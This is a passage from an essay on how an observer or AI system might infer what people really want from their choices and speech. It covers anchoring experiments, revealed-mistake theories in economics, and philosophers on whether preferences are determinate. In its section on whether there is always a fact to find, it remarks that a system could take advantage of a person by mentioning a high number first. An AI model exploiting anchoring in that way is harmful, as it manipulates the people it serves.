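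That figure of a thousand is itself an assumption about how people talk. Her doctor's presence in the room may be the reason she says she wants to abstain. William Desvousges and colleagues showed in the early 1990s how misleading it can be to take people's answers literally. They asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Taken literally, these answers mean that saving another 198,000 birds is worth only $8 more. People were probably expressing how strongly they felt about drowning birds, which the number of birds hardly affected.

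Speech is behaviour, so the observer needs a planner for it too. Speech is still useful evidence, because the biases that affect what people say are partly different from those that affect what they buy. For example, the smell of the bakery doesn't affect the answer the dieter gives at home in the evening.

### How economists handle mistaken choices

Economists traditionally use choices to judge whether a policy makes people better off, so they face the same problem when people make mistakes. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argue in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (2008) that choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences if the economist adds a plausible assumption about what people want.

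A coin can illustrate their reasoning. After five heads in a row, a man prefers winning $9 if the next toss is tails to winning $10 if it is heads. Either he thinks the chance of tails is above 10/19 (52.6%), or money is worth at least 11% more to him when the coin lands tails. His bets on this coin may not distinguish the two explanations. But hardly anyone cares how a coin lands except for the money, and if the economist assumes this, the economist can infer from the bet that the man thinks tails is more likely, which is false because the coin is fair.

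This works because the economist can check the man's belief against a fact about coins. He could do the same for the student who thought his paper would take two weeks. The dieter may have no false beliefs about doughnuts, in which case the economist has nothing to check.

Bernheim and Rangel tried to do without a model of mistakes in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). They count one option as better for a person than another only if she never picks the second when the first is available, whatever the circumstances. If the dieter orders fruit when choosing the evening before but a doughnut at the counter, the rule ranks neither above the other. If she always takes a fresh doughnut over a stale one, it ranks the fresh one higher.

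A system that followed this rule would do little harm but also little good, since it would give no guidance where her choices conflict, which is where she might want help. Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to disregard choices made when the person's judgement was impaired, perhaps using evidence from neuroscience to identify them. That could settle the conflict in favour of fruit, but only by bringing back a model of mistakes. Following the rule also wouldn't reveal a mistake that someone makes every time.

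### Whether there is always a fact to find

These proposals would be easier to judge if we knew that the dieter had one true preference. Lewis thought that the complete facts about a person settle what he wants. He wrote that if someone proved that all the known constraints on interpretation allowed two perfect but very different answers, this would only prove that some constraints were still missing. Everyday cases support him. For example, the student wanted to meet his deadline, and it would be odd to say that this was only one way of describing him.

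Davidson accepted that some choice between interpretations would remain, and compared it to the choice between measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or Celsius. Doubling every reward is harmless in the same way. But the two accounts of the dieter lead to opposite recommendations, so they differ in more than their units.

The best evidence that there isn't always a fact about what someone prefers is that people seem to form some preferences only when asked. Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students whether they would buy various goods for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with high digits named prices 57 to 107% higher than those with low digits. Armstrong and Mindermann use this effect to show how much a full account of human bias would have to include, such as why the effect seems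 to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The effect also suggests that the chocolate may not have been worth any particular amount to a student before anyone mentioned a number.

Kosoy suspects that much of the research on irrationality wouldn't replicate, and even this experiment doesn't suggest that preferences are entirely arbitrary, since nearly all the students offered more for a better wine than for an ordinary one. There may well be a fact about which of two wines someone prefers, but no fact about what either is worth to her, even to within a factor of two. If there is no such fact, a system can't be wrong about it, but it could still take advantage of her by mentioning a high number first.

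### Evidence that could narrow the choice

Researchers have mostly studied these sources of evidence separately. They could compare the sources on the same people, for instance a few hundred who say they are trying to give something up. They would record each participant's purchases, ask what she wants both at the counter and the evening before, and offer to let her pay to have the temptation removed. They would also test whether her cravings predict the pleasure that follows. People in several countries would judge which purchases were mistakes, with the order of the questions varied. A year later, the researchers would show each participant her full record and ask which choices she stands by.

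If these sources usually agreed, it would matter little which of them supplied the assumption. Someone could still insist that the sources all share the same error, and no behaviour would prove him wrong, but he would need a reason to think so. If the sources kept disagreeing about a particular person even after she had all the facts and time to reflect, that would be evidence that she has no single preference. Researchers should decide in advance how much disagreement would count as such evidence.

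Kosoy's proposal first needs a theorem showing that, with computing time included, any two goals with high scores for the same agent lead a helper to nearly the same actions. Researchers could then use simulated agents with known goals and systematic lapses to test whether the rule classifies the lapses as mistakes or as things the agent wants.
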